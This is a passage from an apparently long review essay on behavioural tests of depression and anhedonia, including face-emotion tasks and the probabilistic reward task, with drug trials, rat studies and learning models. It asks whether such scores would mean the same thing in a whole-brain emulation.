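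The affective bias test resembles the FERT mainly in how quickly antidepressants affect the results. A single dose can shift how people read faces, and Gencturk and Unal report that single treatments also change results on the affective bias test. Rats' judgements of ambiguous tones usually change only after repeated doses of the same drugs, according to *The development of translational tasks for preclinical psychedelic research in psychiatry* (2025).

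The affective bias test detects a difference between two states, so it could show whether an edit made an emulation feel better or worse, but it would not detect a steady low mood. A rat that was equally miserable in all four training sessions would have no reason to remember one material as worse than the other, and would choose each about half the time.

### Do antidepressants change the bias before the mood?

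Most antidepressants take weeks to make people feel noticeably better, although they change the brain's chemistry within hours. To explain the delay, Catherine Harmer of the University of Oxford and her colleagues have proposed that the drug first makes the brain's automatic handling of emotional information less negative. The patient doesn't notice this and feels no happier at first. But over the following weeks, a colleague's expression looks friendly instead of hostile, a conversation goes better than it would have, and the patient remembers more of the pleasant parts. They think mood gradually improves as these experiences add up.

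If the theory is right, a face task measures something that helps to produce mood, rather than mood itself, and this can change weeks before mood does. If engineers repaired a fault in an emulation's simulated serotonin system and its FERT scores improved the next day, the emulation might still feel as bad as before.

The theory began with Harmer's early drug studies in the 2000s, which Ramli and colleagues summarise. A single dose of the antidepressant reboxetine made healthy volunteers and unmedicated depressed patients better at recognising happy faces. After seven days on reboxetine or citalopram, healthy volunteers became worse at recognising fear. Reboxetine also reduced their recognition of anger, and citalopram reduced their recognition of disgust. The volunteers' self-reported mood did not change. These studies were small, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that small samples raise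 the risk of false positives.

A stronger test is whether an early change in bias predicts who will recover. Seeberg, Kjaerstad and Miskowiak (2018), *Neural and Behavioral Predictors of Treatment Efficacy on Mood Symptoms and Cognition*, systematically searched the literature up to October 2017 and found only one behavioural study of this question. Patients whose recognition of happy faces improved in the first two weeks on citalopram or reboxetine tended to do better later, but improved recognition of disgust or surprise did not predict how they did.

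Brain scans gave similar results. In *Early changes in emotional processing as a marker of clinical response*, Godlewska, Browning and colleagues (2016) scanned 35 depressed patients before and after their first seven days on escitalopram. During each scan, the patients saw fearful and happy faces for a tenth of a second each and judged whether each face was male or female. After six weeks, 22 patients had at least halved their symptoms. In these patients, the brain's extra response to fearful faces had already fallen more by day seven than in the other 13. The difference appeared in several regions involved in emotion, including the amygdala and the insula. Early improvement in symptoms did not explain it.

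All 35 patients took the drug, so the study can't separate the drug's effect from the effect of expecting to get better. An earlier placebo-controlled trial by the same group found that seven days of escitalopram brought the amygdala's response close to that of healthy people, while placebo did not. This makes it more likely that the drug itself affects the brain, but it doesn't show that a change in the amygdala causes recovery.

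Sarrazin and colleagues looked for the same pattern with a different treatment, transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the front of the brain. They gave 49 depressed patients 20 daily sessions over four weeks, and repeated the FERT after about eight sessions. By the end, 33 patients had at least halved their symptoms. Their misclassification scores had shifted in the positive direction by the second week compared with those of the other 16, a large difference of 1.3 standard deviations. The three measures of how well or how fast patients recognised faces showed no such difference. The patients who improved had apparently become more inclined to give a positive answer, without getting better at telling positive faces from negative ones.

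The study had no sham treatment, and symptoms had already improved substantially by the second FERT, so feeling better may have caused the shift rather than resulted from it. The change in misclassification differed between patients who halved their symptoms and those who didn't, but it did not predict how many points patients' depression scores fell (p = 0.10). With only 16 patients in the smaller group, the true difference between the groups is probably well below 1.3 standard deviations.

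The largest practical test of the idea was the PReDicT trial. Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues (2021), in *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*, recruited 913 depressed patients in five European countries. The patients did a face task and a symptom questionnaire before starting an antidepressant and again a week later. For half of them, an algorithm used the changes to predict whether the drug would work. If it predicted that the drug would not work, the researchers advised the doctor to change the treatment. Doctors changed the medication of 65 per cent of these patients within two weeks, compared with 20 per cent of patients with the same prediction in the other half, whose doctors did not see the prediction.

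After eight weeks, 55.9 per cent of the patients with guided treatment had at least halved their depression scores, against 51.8 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Guided patients had less anxiety at week 8 and functioned better at week 24. However, doctors knew which group each patient was in, and patients could work it out, which may have influenced both results. An economic analysis, *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment* (2026), found nearly identical gains in health-related quality of life and nearly identical savings in the two groups over 24 weeks.

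This failure is stronger evidence against the algorithm than against Harmer's theory, because a shift in emotional bias could be a real step towards recovery and still be too noisy to guide one patient's treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2022) gives the algorithm's accuracy as 57.5 per cent. About 52 per cent of patients responded to ordinary treatment, so predicting success for every patient would have been almost as accurate. The algorithm also combined the face task with answers to the questionnaire, so the faces alone may have contributed even less.

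### Long-term treatment

McKenzie and colleagues studied the effect of stopping antidepressants, using data from a trial in 478 people. Participants had had at least two episodes of depression, had taken antidepressants for more than two years, and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued their medication, while the other half switched gradually to identical-looking placebo pills over about eight weeks. In all, 462 people did the morph task at least once, at the start, after 12 weeks or after a year.

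People who stopped taking antidepressants did not call fewer faces happy than people who continued, as they should have if the drugs work by keeping emotional bias positive. At 12 weeks, the people on placebo called 0.23 *more* faces happy than those still on the drug, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 fewer to 1.0 more. The result after a year was similar, though by then only half the participants were still taking their assigned pills. Yet 56 per cent of the people who stopped relapsed within the year, against 39 per cent of those who continued, so the drugs helped prevent relapse without a detectable effect on how people read faces.

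The 12-week result is good evidence against a lasting effect of any size on this task. It does not rule out a temporary effect at the start of treatment, the period Harmer's theory is mainly about. Stopping a drug in someone who has recovered may also have different effects from starting one in someone who is ill.

Ramli and colleagues compared 54 patients who were still depressed despite taking antidepressants with 45 healthy volunteers, and found no difference on any FERT measure, including misclassification. The patients did show a negative bias with words. They recalled an average of 4.7 positive descriptions that could apply to themselves, against 5.8 for the volunteers, and unlike the volunteers, they did not respond faster to flattering words than to unflattering ones. Ramli and colleagues speculate that the drugs had normalised the patients' reading of faces without lifting their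 mood. They had not tested the patients before treatment, so the patients may instead never have had a bias with faces.

The study was probably too small to detect a subtle difference. Ramli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Dalili and colleagues, who estimated that a study would need 1,230 participants to find the usual difference in recognising emotional faces. Dalili and colleagues also found that depressed people are worse at recognising happiness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust, but about as good as others at recognising sadness. This looks like a general difficulty recognising emotions other than sadness, so a depressed person may do badly on the FERT without being especially ready to see negative emotions.

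Ramli and colleagues' result is more worrying for emulations, because their patients were clearly depressed and still had ordinary FERT scores. A normal score would therefore be weak evidence that an emulation is not depressed. The tasks that did detect a bias require reading and recalling words, which an emulation with damaged language might be unable to do.

### What a score means for one person

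McKenzie and colleagues found that, at the start of the trial, participants called an average of 0.2 fewer faces happy in the morph task for each extra point on the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire about symptoms of depression. Ten extra points, a big difference in how someone feels, would correspond to calling about two fewer faces happy out of 45, but the standard deviation between people was 4.8 faces. If scores on the morph task follow a bell curve, someone who scores ten points higher than another person on the PHQ-9 has about a 62 per cent chance of calling fewer faces happy, compared with 50 per cent if the two measures were unrelated.

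Even 62 per cent may be too high. When McKenzie and colleagues used the data from all three sessions, the slope fell to 0.09 faces per point, or about one face for ten points, which lowers the figure to 55 per cent. The participants were also fairly well when the trial began, so applying these figures to severe depression is partly guesswork. The slope might be steeper in people who are very ill.

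By contrast, among people of the same age and level of depression, those with more anxiety called slightly more faces happy. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that some anxiety may improve performance on a difficult task. At the start of the trial, the estimated effect was also 0.2 faces per point on the anxiety questionnaire, although the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.06). If both estimates are right, an emulation that was very depressed and very anxious could get an average score.

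Comparing a person with their own earlier score should help, because it removes the stable differences between people. In McKenzie and colleagues' trial, scores at the start strongly predicted later ones. *EMOTICOM* (Bland, Roiser and colleagues, 2016) is a set of 16 tests of emotion, motivation and social thinking that includes several face tasks. Bland and colleagues retested 42 people after five to ten days and found moderate to excellent reliability across the set. An emulation has no earlier score of its own when it first runs, but its donor could have one if they did the task before the scan.

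### Faults that look like a negative bias

Partial loss of vision could lower an emulation's score on the morph task, just as low mood would. Participants typically called the faintest smile sad, so if blurred vision made broader smiles look faint, the emulation would probably call some of those sad as well. If its vision then failed completely, it would have to guess, and its score would rise again.

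Face blindness, or prosopagnosia, is an inability to recognise people by their faces despite adequate eyesight. Some people with it can read expressions normally, but others can't. An emulation that couldn't read expressions normally might rely on single features, such as lowered eyebrows, and call a squinting, smiling face angry.

The FERT also requires the subject to understand the words on its seven keys. If an emulation no longer knew what "happy" meant, it might avoid that key, and four of the six remaining keys are negative. Its loss of vocabulary would then look like a negative bias in recognising faces.

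Two more tasks would help to tell these faults from low mood. In the first, the emulation sees the same faces for the same length of time but judges something other than emotion. It could judge age, as in Bland and colleagues' task, where people say whether a face belongs to a child, a young adult, a middle-aged person or an elderly one. It could also judge whether the face is male or female, as in Godlewska and colleagues' task. In the second, the emulation matches expressions without using words. It sees one face, then two faces of other people, and picks the one with the same expression. Because the faces belong to different people, it can't just look for the same photograph. Researchers already use emotional face matching in brain-scanning studies of antidepressants, and Seeberg and colleagues include one such study in their review.

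The results to expect are roughly as follows.

| Cause | Naming the emotion | Judging age or sex | Matching clear expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | Leans towards negative answers | Normal | Normal |
| Poor vision | Poor, especially for faint expressions | Poor if fine detail matters | Poor, and poor with objects too |
| Face blindness that affects expressions | Poor | May be poor | Poor, but normal with objects |
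| Loss of emotion words | Poor or erratic | Normal | Normal |

The age and sex tasks can be too easy. Hair and the outline of the head often reveal a person's sex, and a subject could see both while missing a slight curve of the mouth. Testers could crop and adjust the photographs until healthy people find these tasks as hard as recognising emotion. They should also rely on accuracy rather than speed, because mood may affect how quickly people respond even when emotion is irrelevant to the task. In Sarrazin and colleagues' study, patients who became slower at judging the sex of happy faces tended to improve more, perhaps because the smiles had begun to distract them, though the association was only just significant (p = 0.049).

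The morph task could also use matching instead of words. The two keys could be labelled with photographs of a broad smile and a miserable face rather than "happy" and "sad", and the subject would match each ambiguous face to one of them. A subject might do this by comparing mouth shapes, without recognising any emotion. Replacing the photographs with recordings of laughter and sobbing would prevent that, if the emulation can hear.

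## The probabilistic reward task

The probabilistic reward task (PRT) is meant to detect indifference to reward, which can confound the ambiguous midpoint task because indifference to money can look like pessimism there. Instead of asking people what they enjoy, researchers give them a dull visual task with small cash prizes and measure how far the prizes bias their answers towards one key. If anhedonia makes rewards matter less, the bias should be weaker in people who have it.

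### The task and its two scores

In *Toward an Objective Characterization of an Anhedonic Phenotype*, Pizzagalli, Jahn and O'Shea (2005) adapted the task from a design by Tripp and Alsop. Each trial starts with an asterisk, followed by a cartoon face with no mouth. Half a second later, a mouth appears on the face for 100 milliseconds. It is either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long, and the participant presses one key for short and another for long. The difference is small and the mouth vanishes quickly, so people are often unsure which length they saw. The task has three blocks of 100 trials and takes about half an hour. Each block has 50 short mouths and 50 long ones.

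In each block, for 40 of their correct answers, participants see a message that they have won 5 cents. Thirty of these rewards are for identifying one of the mouths, called the rich stimulus, and ten are for identifying the other, called the lean stimulus. The short mouth is rich for half the participants and the long mouth for the rest. Participants know that some correct answers will earn nothing, but not that one mouth is rewarded three times as often as the other. They get no feedback on wrong answers. If someone answers wrongly when a reward is due, the computer saves the reward for their next correct answer to the same mouth, which keeps the ratio close to three to one for everybody.

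Most people come to favour the key for the rich mouth. Two formulas separate this preference from how well they can see the difference:

response bias = 0.5 × log₁₀ [(rich correct × lean incorrect) / (rich incorrect × lean correct)]

discriminability = 0.5 × log₁₀ [(rich correct × lean correct) / (rich incorrect × lean incorrect)]

Suppose a participant correctly identifies 42 of the 50 rich mouths and 30 of the 50 lean ones in one block, so they call 8 rich mouths lean and 20 lean mouths rich. Their response bias is 0.5 × log₁₀ [(42 × 20) / (8 × 30)] = 0.27, and their discriminability is 0.5 × log₁₀ [(42 × 30) / (8 × 20)] = 0.45. Another participant also gets 72 right, but with 37 rich mouths and 35 lean ones. Their discriminability is nearly the same, at 0.41, but their response bias is only 0.04.

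The table adds three more extreme cases. Researchers usually add 0.5 to each count because a zero count would make the formulas unusable. Only the last row includes this correction.

| Participant | Rich correct | Lean correct | Response bias | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the rich key | 42 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Hardly favours either key | 37 | 35 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Sees the difference well | 46 | 46 | 0 | 1.06 |
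| Guesses evenly | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always presses the rich key | 50 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

A response bias near zero can come from someone the rewards don't affect, someone who sees the mouths clearly enough not to guess, or someone who can't tell them apart and presses at random. An emulation with coarse vision might score zero on both response bias and discriminability. If it noticed that one key was rewarded more often and stuck to that key, it would have a very large response bias instead. Testers therefore need both measures.

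A block of 100 trials is also a small sample. For a participant as accurate as the first one in the table, chance alone would typically change the response bias by about 0.1 from one block to the next.

### Depressed students and patients

Pizzagalli, Jahn and O'Shea tested 62 Harvard undergraduates and compared those with the lowest and highest scores on a depression questionnaire. In the 21 students with few symptoms, response bias rose from 0.09 in the first block to 0.21 in the third. In the 15 students with the most symptoms, it did not rise. The two groups had similar discriminability and reaction times. Students in both groups collected about 118 of the 120 available rewards, so less exposure to the difference in pay does not explain why bias failed to rise in those with more symptoms.

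This is fairly thin evidence. The groups differed only in how their bias changed over the blocks, and that difference only just reached statistical significance. Of the 61 students in one analysis, 22 had a lower bias in the third block than in the first, which Pizzagalli and colleagues took as a sign that the rewards had not affected them. But if each block's score varies by about 0.1 by chance, the difference between two blocks varies by about 0.15. The students' average rise was only 0.06. Even if every student's true bias had risen by that much, about a third would have shown a fall, which is close to the 36 per cent who did.

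Chance can't be the whole explanation, because when 25 of the students repeated the task about five weeks later, the changes in their bias on the two occasions correlated at 0.57. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the entry *Toward an objective characterization of an anhedonic phenotype* lists one attempt to repeat the 2005 study, by Blain and colleagues in 2021. They found no significant association between reward sensitivity and depression, and the atlas records the replication as failed.

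*Reduced hedonic capacity in major depressive disorder* (Pizzagalli, Iosifescu and colleagues, 2009), the first study of patients, gave a clearer result. It compared 23 unmedicated depressed patients with 25 healthy people. The healthy people identified the rich mouth correctly 14 percentage points more often than the lean one, while the patients' gap was 7 points. The patients' response bias was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, and their discriminability was no worse.

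The depressed students in the first study had started out much like the others and then failed to develop a bias, but the patients had a lower bias than the healthy people throughout, and the change over the three blocks did not differ between groups. Pizzagalli and colleagues suggest that the healthy people in the second study learned so quickly that they reached their ceiling in the first block. Their bias rose between the first and second halves of that block, which supports this explanation. A tester who had followed the first study and scored only the rise from block one to block three would have missed the patients' deficit.

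The researchers then looked at what people did immediately after different outcomes. Patients were as likely as healthy people to mistake a lean mouth for a rich one after a reward for the rich mouth, but less likely to do so after a correct answer to the rich mouth that earned nothing. They were also more likely than healthy people to miss a rich mouth just after winning a reward for a lean one. It seems that patients responded to each reward as it came, but were worse at building a lasting preference from the whole run of rewards.

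*Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues, which found that depressed people had an average deficit in reward bias of 0.64 standard deviations. This was the largest deficit the paper lists, compared with 0.35 for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards and punishments in general. If scores follow a bell curve, a depressed person has about a 68 per cent chance of showing a weaker reward bias than a healthy person. That is close to the 69 per cent for Aylward and colleagues' patients in the midpoint task, so reward bias is no better for classifying individuals.

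The 2026 study itself used a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly among several options whose payoffs change. People with anhedonic traits learned normally, which is evidence against a broad impairment in learning from reward and punishment. If a weak response bias is a real feature of depression, it is probably a narrower problem than an inability to learn which options are rewarded.

### Smaller rewards or slower learning?

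A person could show a weak bias because each reward matters less to them, or because they learn more slowly from it. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these explanations in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* by reanalysing 392 sessions of the task from six datasets, including the student and patient studies.

In their model, a person has an expectation, Q, of the reward that a key will bring, and updates it after each trial:

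new Q = old Q + ε × (ρ × r − old Q)

Here r is 1 if a reward arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Reward sensitivity, ρ, is how much the reward is worth to that person. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what they got and what they expected. The learning rate, ε, is the fraction (between 0 and 1) of that error they add to their expectation.

Suppose that ρ is 1, ε is 0.1 and Q starts at zero. The first reward raises Q to 0.1, and a second raises it to 0.19. A trial without a reward then lowers it to 0.171. If pressing a key is rewarded 60 per cent of the time, its Q will eventually fluctuate around 0.6. Halving the reward sensitivity lowers that level to 0.3, while halving the learning rate leaves it at 0.6 but about doubles the time taken to reach it. The person favours the better key more strongly when the difference between the two keys' expectations is bigger.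 So someone who values rewards less should end up with a permanently smaller bias, while a slow learner should catch up if the task lasts long enough.

Huys and colleagues also had to allow for people's uncertainty about which mouth they had just seen. The best-fitting version of their model had a setting for this. A value of 1 means that people use only what they have learned about the mouth on the screen, and 0.5 means that they ignore the mouth altogether. The average was 0.53, so people had mostly learned that one key pays better and hardly connected this with the mouths.

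Depression and self-reported anhedonia seemed to be linked to lower reward sensitivity rather than slower learning. A single low dose of pramipexole, a drug for Parkinson's disease, instead mainly slowed learning in healthy volunteers. Pramipexole mimics dopamine, but at low doses it probably reduces the brief bursts of dopamine that signal prediction errors. The threat of an electric shock seemed to affect both reward sensitivity and learning.

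The evidence on depression is weaker than this summary suggests. When Huys and colleagues assumed that patients and healthy people differed in only one of the two settings, the evidence strongly favored reward sensitivity over learning rate. But neither assumption was clearly better than assuming no difference. A slightly lower value of one setting can also partly make up for a slightly higher value of the other. And a difference in reward sensitivity doesn't fit well with the earlier analysis of the same patients, which found that they responded normally to a reward on the previous trial.

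*Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (Brown, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), another study of reward learning, found the reverse. Depressed people with more anhedonia had lower learning rates and *higher* sensitivity to outcomes. On present evidence, a weak response bias doesn't show whether a person values rewards less or learns from them more slowly.

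### The task in rats

The PRT is easier to adapt to other species than the face tasks are, because an animal can learn it from rewards alone. In the first version for rats, the animals pressed one lever after the shorter of two tones and another after the longer. Correct answers to one tone earned food three times as often as correct answers to the other, and the rats came to favour the lever for the tone rewarded more often.

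In *Empirical validation of a touchscreen probabilistic reward task in rats*, Kangas, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) replaced the tones with lines on a touchscreen, which are closer to the human task. A hungry rat sees a long or short line and touches a box on the left or right, and correct touches can earn sweetened condensed milk. The rats first learned the rule with a reward for every correct answer. They needed about 15 sessions to get at least 80 per cent right, compared with around 40 training sessions in the version with tones. In the main test, the rats received milk for 60 per cent of correct answers to one line and 20 per cent of correct answers to the other.

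Kangas and colleagues then varied the rewards and the line lengths separately. The rats' response bias grew as the reward ratio increased from 2:1 to 4:1, and averaged close to zero when both lines were rewarded equally. Changing the difference in length between the lines changed discriminability. This is good evidence, from behavior alone, that the two formulas measure different things.

Drugs provide the most useful comparison between rats and people. A low dose of pramipexole reduced response bias both in healthy volunteers and in the rats that heard tones. But the rats also became slower and worse at telling the tones apart, so the drug did more than weaken the effect of reward. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, strengthened the bias in both versions of the rat task. Rats stressed by repeated defeats from other rats had a weaker bias than undisturbed rats, and a second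 laboratory has replicated this finding.

The task also has versions for mice and monkeys. All versions reward the answers unequally, use the same two formulas, and produce a preference for the more rewarded answer that discriminability does not explain. Other details vary. For example, people are told the rules at the start, whereas animals learn them over weeks.

The rules for rewards differ as well. In Kangas and colleagues' task, a fixed percentage of correct answers earns a reward, so a rat that can't tell which line it saw does best to choose the rich one. It should choose the lean one only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that it saw that line. A person doing the human task has much less to gain from a bias, because the computer saves any reward they miss for later.

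### Fast answers and full earnings

The main challenge to the usual interpretation of response bias has come partly from Pizzagalli, who invented the task. Pizzagalli co-wrote *Dissecting the impact of depression on decision-making* (Lawlor, Webb and colleagues, 2020) and *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression* (Dillon, Belleau and colleagues, 2024).

Lawlor and colleagues' larger sample had 258 unmedicated depressed adults and 36 healthy people. The depressed group had poorer discriminability and so earned fewer rewards, but their response bias was no weaker. The bias was strong in the fastest 30 per cent of answers and much weaker in the rest.

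Dillon and colleagues found the same pattern in a new group of depressed patients. When these patients answered quickly, they often pressed the rich key whichever mouth they had seen. When they took longer, they identified the rich and lean mouths almost equally well. Similarly, a goalkeeper who has learned that a striker usually shoots to the left might dive before the ball moves, and judge the shot properly only when there is time to wait.

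The drift diffusion model accounts for this with a starting point nearer the boundary for the rich key, so a person needs less evidence to press it. In the midpoint task, human data favour a change in drift instead. A weak bias in the PRT suggests that a person is less ready to press the rich key before they have taken in the cue. Someone could have a weak bias in the PRT and a normal score on the midpoint task, or the reverse, so the two tasks are not interchangeable measures of low mood.

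In Dillon and colleagues' study, patients' earnings correlated with their discriminability but not with their response bias (−0.02 in one session and 0.01 in the other). A patient who was good at telling the mouths apart could have earned more with no bias than another patient with a strong bias. Dillon and colleagues conclude that a weak response bias is not necessarily a sign of anhedonia.

This objection is right about sharp-eyed participants, but earnings are a poor test of what response bias measures. The computer saves missed rewards for later, so anyone who gets a reasonable share of the answers right will collect nearly all the rewards. The students in the 2005 study earned almost the same amount whether or not they developed a bias. A bias can show that rewards influence behaviour even if it barely changes earnings.

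A more serious problem is that the depressed patients often had a bias. In Dillon and colleagues' study, they favoured the rich key in both sessions, although they were ill enough to be seeking treatment. The study had no healthy group, so their bias may have been somewhat weaker than normal, but it was clearly present. Their drift rate was lower than in earlier studies, which means they took in evidence about the mouths slowly. This fits the poorer discriminability in Lawlor and colleagues' patients. Slow drift is not specific to depression, and tiredness may have contributed, because Dillon's patients did the task after a brain scan.

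Defenders of response bias point out that the depressed groups in both the student study and the first patient study had normal discriminability, so poor perception can't explain their weaker bias. The patients were about 135 milliseconds slower on average than the healthy people, but the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for speed. Drugs that alter dopamine also shift the bias in the expected direction. Dillon and colleagues add that depression varies greatly between people, and that a depressed group can have a weaker bias than healthy people but still have some. They recommend collecting much larger samples, identifying the people with no bias, and studying what is unusual about them.

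These replies reasonably support the claims that reward affects response bias and that depression sometimes weakens it. They are much less useful for assessing a single subject, which requires knowing why that subject's score is low.

### Predicting who benefits from bupropion

If response bias reflects the state of the brain's reward system, it might help doctors to choose a drug. Bupropion, an antidepressant that increases dopamine and noradrenaline signalling, is the obvious candidate. Dillon and colleagues cite a study by Ang and colleagues of patients who switched to bupropion after they did not improve on sertraline, another antidepressant. Those who improved on bupropion had shown a *stronger* response bias before treatment than those who did not.

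Dillon and colleagues suggest that bupropion may work best in people whose reward system is still fairly intact. One might expect the opposite if the drug worked by repairing a weak response to reward.

Their own trial supports this only in part. They had scores from before treatment for 26 patients who switched to bupropion after not improving on placebo. Twelve then improved and 14 did not. Ordinary response bias did not differ between these two groups, but the starting point in the drift diffusion model did. Six of the patients who failed to improve had lower starting points than every patient who improved.

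With 26 patients and several measures to compare, one such difference could easily be due to chance. Patients also did the task a second time, about a week before switching to bupropion. If performance before bupropion predicted their response to it, this later session should have predicted it at least as well, but the difference between the groups was weaker. The comparison is less exact because the samples at the two sessions differed slightly. *Pro-dopaminergic pharmacological interventions for anhedonia in depression* (2025), a review of studies in humans and animals, notes that abnormalities in reward processing are too small to be useful for clinical prediction in depressed patients, and the bupropion results are not strong enough to overturn that conclusion.

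### How stable the scores are

Response bias is quite consistent within a single session. Dillon and colleagues calculated it separately from the odd and even trials and estimated its reliability at 0.85 in the first session and 0.84 in the second. The correlation between the two sessions, about three weeks apart, was 0.59. A lasting preference for one key is unlikely to have inflated this figure, because they changed which key went with the rich mouth. But every patient received bupropion or placebo between the sessions, and real changes in their condition may have lowered it.

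0.59 is a little better than the 0.48 that Pike and colleagues found for the midpoint task, though with only 34 patients the difference means little. At 0.59, about one person in 20 would shift by 1.8 standard deviations or more between sessions, which is nearly three times the average gap between depressed and healthy people in Halahakoon and colleagues' meta-analysis. A single drop in an emulation's response bias would therefore be weak evidence that its mood had worsened.

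Averaging over several sessions would reduce the noise, but performance may change with practice. In Dillon and colleagues' study, patients' bias grew from block to block in the first session, but in the second it was present from the start and did not grow. For repeated tests of the same subject, the average bias over all three blocks is therefore a better measure than the increase from block to block.

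The more detailed measure that Huys and colleagues proposed does not solve the problem. When Dillon and colleagues estimated each patient's reward sensitivity from the odd trials and again from the even trials, the two estimates were essentially unrelated. Splitting the session into a first and second half suited a model of gradual learning better, but reliability was still only about 0.5. The model may be useful for comparing large groups, but a tester can't use it to determine how much one subject values a reward.

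Severe impairment can also make the scores unusable. Dillon and colleagues discarded 10 of 59 datasets from the first session and 13 of 57 from the second, mostly because too many answers were much too fast or slow, or because the patient had earned too few rewards for the rich mouth. These rules make sense in a group study, but a badly depressed or badly damaged subject might fail them every time, leaving the tester with no result for the subject they were worried about.

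### Response bias and pleasure

Rømer Thomsen (2015), in *Measuring anhedonia*, divides reward into wanting, liking and learning. Anhedonia can involve a failure of any of the three, so someone with it might not look forward to a meal, not enjoy it, or not remember to go back to the restaurant. Rømer Thomsen notes that people are not always aware of such a failure, which is one reason to combine questionnaires with tests of behaviour.

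The PRT mainly measures whether people return to choices that were rewarded. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that even their measure of reward sensitivity is a form of wanting, because it describes how past rewards affect later choices. They suggest that a reward may influence choices less because the person enjoyed it less, but the task has no separate measure of enjoyment. They also point out that several studies found no direct link between people's scores for anhedonia, a reported loss of pleasure, and how pleasant they find a sugar solution.

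Kangas and colleagues' results with drugs are a further reason not to equate response bias with pleasure. Along with amphetamine, they gave rats scopolamine, which can relieve depression quickly in patients, and oxycodone, an opioid painkiller that can cause euphoria. Scopolamine strengthened the rats' bias, but oxycodone did not. If response bias simply rose with pleasure, oxycodone should have been among the drugs most likely to raise it. The rats may not have felt euphoric, and a drug that makes an animal feel good all the time might not make one particular reward more influential. Even so, the oxycodone result casts doubt on response bias as a measure of how good an animal feels.

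A weak response bias is most informative when discriminability is normal and the result repeats over several sessions with the keys swapped. We can then reasonably conclude that this reward has little lasting influence on what the subject does. The cause could be low reward value, slow learning, poor memory for past outcomes or a determination to be accurate, and only low reward value is close to a loss of pleasure. A clear bias shows that the subject can learn from the reward and that the reward still affects its choices. That counts against a complete loss of interest in rewards but doesn't rule out depression, since Dillon and colleagues' patients also had a clear bias and were depressed enough to enter a drug trial.

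## Whether a task score would mean the same in an emulation

Suppose that an emulation does the probabilistic reward task and shows a weak response bias. In a living person, that would be mild evidence of low mood. Drawing the same conclusion about the emulation takes four premises:

1. In living people, the score varies with mood.
2. It does so because certain brain processes connect the two.
3. The emulation reproduces those processes.
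4. Nothing else about the emulation changes the score.

If all four were true, the emulation's score would be about as informative as the same score from a living person, but each is open to a serious objection.

### The link with mood in living people

The link between response bias and depression may be weaker than the 0.64 standard deviation gap in Halahakoon and colleagues' meta-analysis. Cheng, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults*, gave the task to 726 people aged 13 to 31. Those with a depressive disorder had a weaker bias than those with no psychiatric history, but the difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations and only just significant (p = 0.048). This means a depressed person has about a 56 per cent chance of scoring below a healthy one. The study detected no link between the severity of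 people's anhedonia and their bias.

A weak bias was also common in this sample. The average bias was 0.07 and the standard deviation 0.19, so if the scores follow a bell curve, more than a third of these young people had no bias or leaned towards the less rewarded key.

The reply is that weak evidence still has some value. If the meta-analysis is right, a response bias one standard deviation below the healthy average is about 1.5 times as likely in a depressed person as in a healthy one. On Cheng and colleagues' result, it is 1.2 times as likely. The premise is probably true, but we shouldn't expect a single score from an emulation to be stronger evidence than this.

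### The brain processes behind the link

The best evidence that response bias depends on particular brain processes comes from drug studies. Two drugs raised response bias in Kangas and colleagues' rats. Amphetamine did so without changing discriminability, which is how well the rats could tell the lines apart. Scopolamine reduced discriminability, and at the highest dose three of the eight rats stopped responding altogether. *Translational Assessments of Reward Responsiveness in the Marmoset* argues that a change in response bias is most meaningful when discriminability stays the same, which makes the amphetamine result the stronger evidence. Opioids may also play a part. *Functional Polymorphism of the Mu-Opioid Receptor Gene (OPRM1) Influences Reinforcement Learning* links a gene for an opioid receptor to learning in people, although oxycodone, which acts on the same receptor, did not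 change the rats' bias.

But showing that dopamine can change the score doesn't show that low mood changes it through dopamine. Cheng and colleagues tried to find out what differs in depression by combining a learning model with the drift diffusion model. As in Huys and colleagues' model, people learn an expected value, Q, for each key. The difference between the two values then moves the starting point of the decision towards the better key:

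starting point = 1 / (1 + e^(−B × (Q rich − Q lean)))

A starting point of 0.5 is halfway between the two answers. B determines how strongly a person's expectations affect their readiness to press a key. Suppose two people have both learned that the rich key is worth 0.3 more than the lean one. If B is 2 for the first person and 1 for the second, the first starts at 0.65 and the second at 0.57. The second will show a weaker bias despite having learned just as much.

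Depressed participants had a lower B (p = 0.01), but more severe anhedonia was associated with slower intake of evidence about the mouths rather than with a lower B. The diagnosis and the symptom therefore seem to affect performance in different ways. The estimates of B are also imprecise. When Cheng and colleagues simulated participants with known values of B, their estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.54.

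An emulation might reproduce whatever connects mood to response bias even if nobody understands it, just as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. If the copy is complete, that connection will be in it. But builders who don't know which processes matter can't tell which ones are safe to leave out, so the copy has to be more complete than it would if they knew.

### Whether the emulation reproduces those processes

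Builders will almost certainly leave out some of the brain's biology. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) grades models by how much of it they include. For chemical signalling, the grades range from no modulators to one, then several, then systems that interact and regulate each other. Only the top grade counts as a faithful emulation. An emulation with simulated dopamine but little else might learn from rewards and still lack whatever connects that learning to mood.

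Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, raise the possibility that less accurate emulations that use fewer resources could develop mental disorders that do not occur in nature. A weak response bias might then accompany a state that no patient has ever been in, so studies of patients would be little help in interpreting the bias.

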